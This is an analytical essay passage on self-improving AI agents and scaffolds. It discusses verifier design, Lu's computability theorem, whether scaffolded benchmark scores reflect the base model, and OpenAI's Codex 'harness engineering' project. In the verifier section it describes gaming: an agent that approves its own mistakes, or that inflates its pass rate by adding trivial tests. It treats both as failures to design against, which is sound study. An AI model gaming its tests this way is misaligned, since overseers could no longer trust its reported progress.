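A program that can rewrite itself avoids one form of this regress. Ren and colleagues write the process in a way that makes the point clear. Let Σ be the current scaffold and F the feedback from its runs. In slightly simplified notation,

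candidate = I_Σ(Σ, F)

new Σ = candidate if V(candidate) = 1, otherwise the old Σ

I is the improvement procedure, and V is the check that accepts or rejects its work. I has a subscript because the procedure is part of the scaffold and changes when the scaffold does, so nobody needs to add another agent to improve it. V has no subscript because it stays outside the scaffold, so self-editing code leaves open the question of who checks V.

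Moving V inside would be easy to program, but an agent that both proposes and accepts changes can approve its own mistakes, which Ren and colleagues call a "self-confirming loop". They suggest letting V evolve only by adding tests, which people would audit.

Even under that rule, an agent can raise its score without improving. If it passes 6 of 10 tests and then adds 30 trivial ones that it also passes, its score rises from 60% to 90%. To prevent this, the rule must ignore percentages and require, for example, that a new version pass every test the old one passed and at least one of the original tests that the old one failed.

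The best reply to the regress argument is that people have fixed parts too, so if a fixed part were enough to transfer the credit elsewhere, no engineer would deserve any. An engineer can't redesign her own nervous system, and she didn't choose the drives that make her care about success.

Critics can respond that the content of the fixed level matters, because people build an evaluator for each new kind of task but don't have to rebuild an engineer's nervous system before each job. That distinction is fair, but critics who draw it give up the claim that any fixed level is disqualifying. The remaining question is a practical one about how much people must supply per task, which is the quantity e from the reuse argument.

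### What computability theory proves

Lu (2026) proves in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that self-revision can't expand the set of problems an agent can solve in principle. This result might seem to revive the stronger claim.

The theorem concerns problems with yes-or-no answers. A program may consult some source of answers A, which mathematicians call an oracle. C(A) is the set of all problems that at least one program can decide with the help of A, always stopping with the correct answer. Now take an agent that can rewrite every part of itself. Let s₀ be its complete starting state, including its solver, memory, evaluator and improvement procedure. Each revision produces a new state:

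sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ)

Here T is a rule that a program can carry out by consulting A. Lu proves that if this process always stops with the correct answer to a problem, then the problem was already in C(A).

The proof is that a single ordinary program can compute the starting state, apply T repeatedly, and read off the answer. The agent's improvement procedure is data to that program, so it doesn't matter how often the procedure rewrites itself. No such agent can therefore decide whether each program that uses A eventually stops. This is the halting problem for those programs, and by Turing's argument no program with the same resources can solve it.

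This does not limit practical ability, as Lu stresses, because C(A) ignores time and memory. A problem counts as solvable whether it takes a second or a billion years. In one of Lu's examples, an agent keeps adding to a table of answers that it can look up instantly, so it becomes faster on more and more questions while staying within C(A). The Darwin Gödel Machine's seed and its best agent likewise differ greatly in how many bugs they fix, but the theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

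Lu also shows that a language model run with a step limit is an ordinary computable function, so access to one adds nothing to C(A). By this standard the base model contributes nothing either, which neither side of the dispute believes.

The paper's main subject is more relevant to evaluators. It asks when a learner can dismiss its teacher and be certain of every future answer. In one of Lu's examples, a learner asks a teacher about whole numbers. The correct rule is to answer yes when exactly one of a number's last two binary digits is 1. A rival rule answers yes when the third digit from the right is 1:

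| Number | In binary | Correct rule | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | no | no |
| 5 | 101 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 110 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 001 | yes | no |

A learner that has asked about 3, 5 and 6 can't tell the rules apart. If it knows in advance that the answer depends on whether the number of 1s in certain of the last three binary digits is odd, then asking about 1, 2 and 4 is enough to identify the rule. But the teacher's answers don't provide that knowledge about the family of rules, so someone has to supply it or prove it.

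Lu proves that no general procedure can always turn arbitrary programs into a complete test of which one is right. For example, one program might always output 0, while another outputs 1 for the number t if some chosen computation stops within t steps, and 0 otherwise. Any finite set of test numbers that was sure to reveal a difference between the two programs would also reveal whether the computation ever stops, so a procedure that could always find such a set would solve the halting problem.

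None of this shows that people must supply what the agent lacks, since nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem either. Lu finds human input necessary only when a person is the sole source of information the task requires. Suppose someone privately prefers one of two outcomes, and nothing else the agent can observe reveals which. The agent can't be sure of choosing correctly until that person tells it, though one truthful message is enough.

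### Two claims that need different answers

People use the smuggled-intelligence objection to support two claims. One is that a scaffolded score overstates what the base model can do. The other is that capable agents need a human designer for each new task. AI-designed scaffolds do little to weaken the claim about scores, but they weaken the claim about designers much more.

A score measures the model and scaffold together, whoever wrote the scaffold. In AFlow and most of the Meta-Harness experiments, a stronger model designed scaffolds for a weaker one, so the weaker model still had outside help. Live-SWE-agent, Self-Harness and AutoHarness provide better evidence about the base model because that model wrote the changes itself. But AutoHarness needed many rounds of feedback to produce a program that plays a game on its own, so its result measures what Gemini 2.5 Flash can achieve with that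 much feedback rather than how well it plays without it.

Lu also distinguishes between help an agent receives while people build it, while it learns, and while it works. Removing a teacher at the end doesn't show that the agent learned without one. Similarly, a finished scaffold may run without its meta agent or evaluator, but its score still reflects both.

However, scaffolded scores don't always overstate a model's ability. A poor scaffold can hide an ability, as when ARC Prize's harness deleted a model's earlier reasoning. Kim and colleagues' coverage results also suggest that optimised scaffolds often make a model more reliable at tasks it could already solve some of the time. It makes sense to publish the model's score with a minimal scaffold as well, and to say who designed the other scaffold and with what feedback.

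The evidence counts more strongly against the claim that each task needs a human designer. Self-Harness nearly doubled GLM-5's score on held-out AppWorld tasks, and no person wrote the edits. This is good evidence that GLM-5 could adapt a scaffold to a new kind of task within a structure that people had prepared, though it is a poor guide to how GLM-5 would perform in an ordinary scaffold. The strong results for mini-SWE-agent weaken the claim further.

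The objection holds in a weaker form, because someone must still decide what counts as success and find a way to check it. This work is closer to a client's job than a designer's, although writing a good test can take as much expertise as writing the scaffold. Every search in the table used tasks that a program could score, and there is little evidence that these methods work where nobody can write an automatic test.

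### A product with no hand-typed code

In *Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world*, OpenAI engineer Lopopolo (2026) describes this division of labour in a team that spent five months building an internal software product under a rule that people would write none of the code. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the application, its tests, its documentation and the tools for checking it. The result was about a million lines of code and 1,500 accepted changes. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, but gives no method for the estimate.

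Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed. When it failed, the engineers looked for what was missing and had Codex build it. They arranged for Codex to start its own copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser and search its logs. Codex could then reproduce a bug and check its own fix.

The engineers also had to learn how to instruct Codex. One large file of instructions worked badly because it crowded out the task and soon went out of date, so they replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. They also required the code to follow a fixed order of layers, which determines which parts may depend on which. Codex wrote the programs that enforce this order, but the engineers decided to impose it.

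Codex tended to copy patterns it found in the code, including bad ones. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up the results. The engineers then wrote their standards as rules and had Codex check regularly for violations. This is the reuse argument on a small scale, since a person makes a judgement once and the system applies it to every later change.

People still set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and confirmed that the results were right. As Codex produced more code, their capacity to check it became the bottleneck. The project went further than the eight research systems in that Codex also wrote tests and other parts of the evaluation. Human review became optional, and Codex could often merge its own changes. Codex was also supposed to consult a person when a decision required judgement, which the research systems had no way to do.

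The account is OpenAI's description of its own product and has no comparison group. Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* that OpenAI has an interest in readers believing that AI can maintain code. She also finds that the measures described are mostly meant to keep the code orderly, and that the account does not explain how the team verified that the product does what it should. This gap is serious because deciding whether software behaves correctly is the hardest part of the evaluator to hand over to AI.

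She also points out that the team worked on its harness for five months and did far more than write instructions. In her view, the team gained reliability by restricting what Codex could build. Lopopolo likewise warns against assuming that Codex would work as independently elsewhere "without similar investment". In terms of the formula above, OpenAI has shown that a large S can make e small for each new feature of one product. It has not reported how much of that investment a second product would need.
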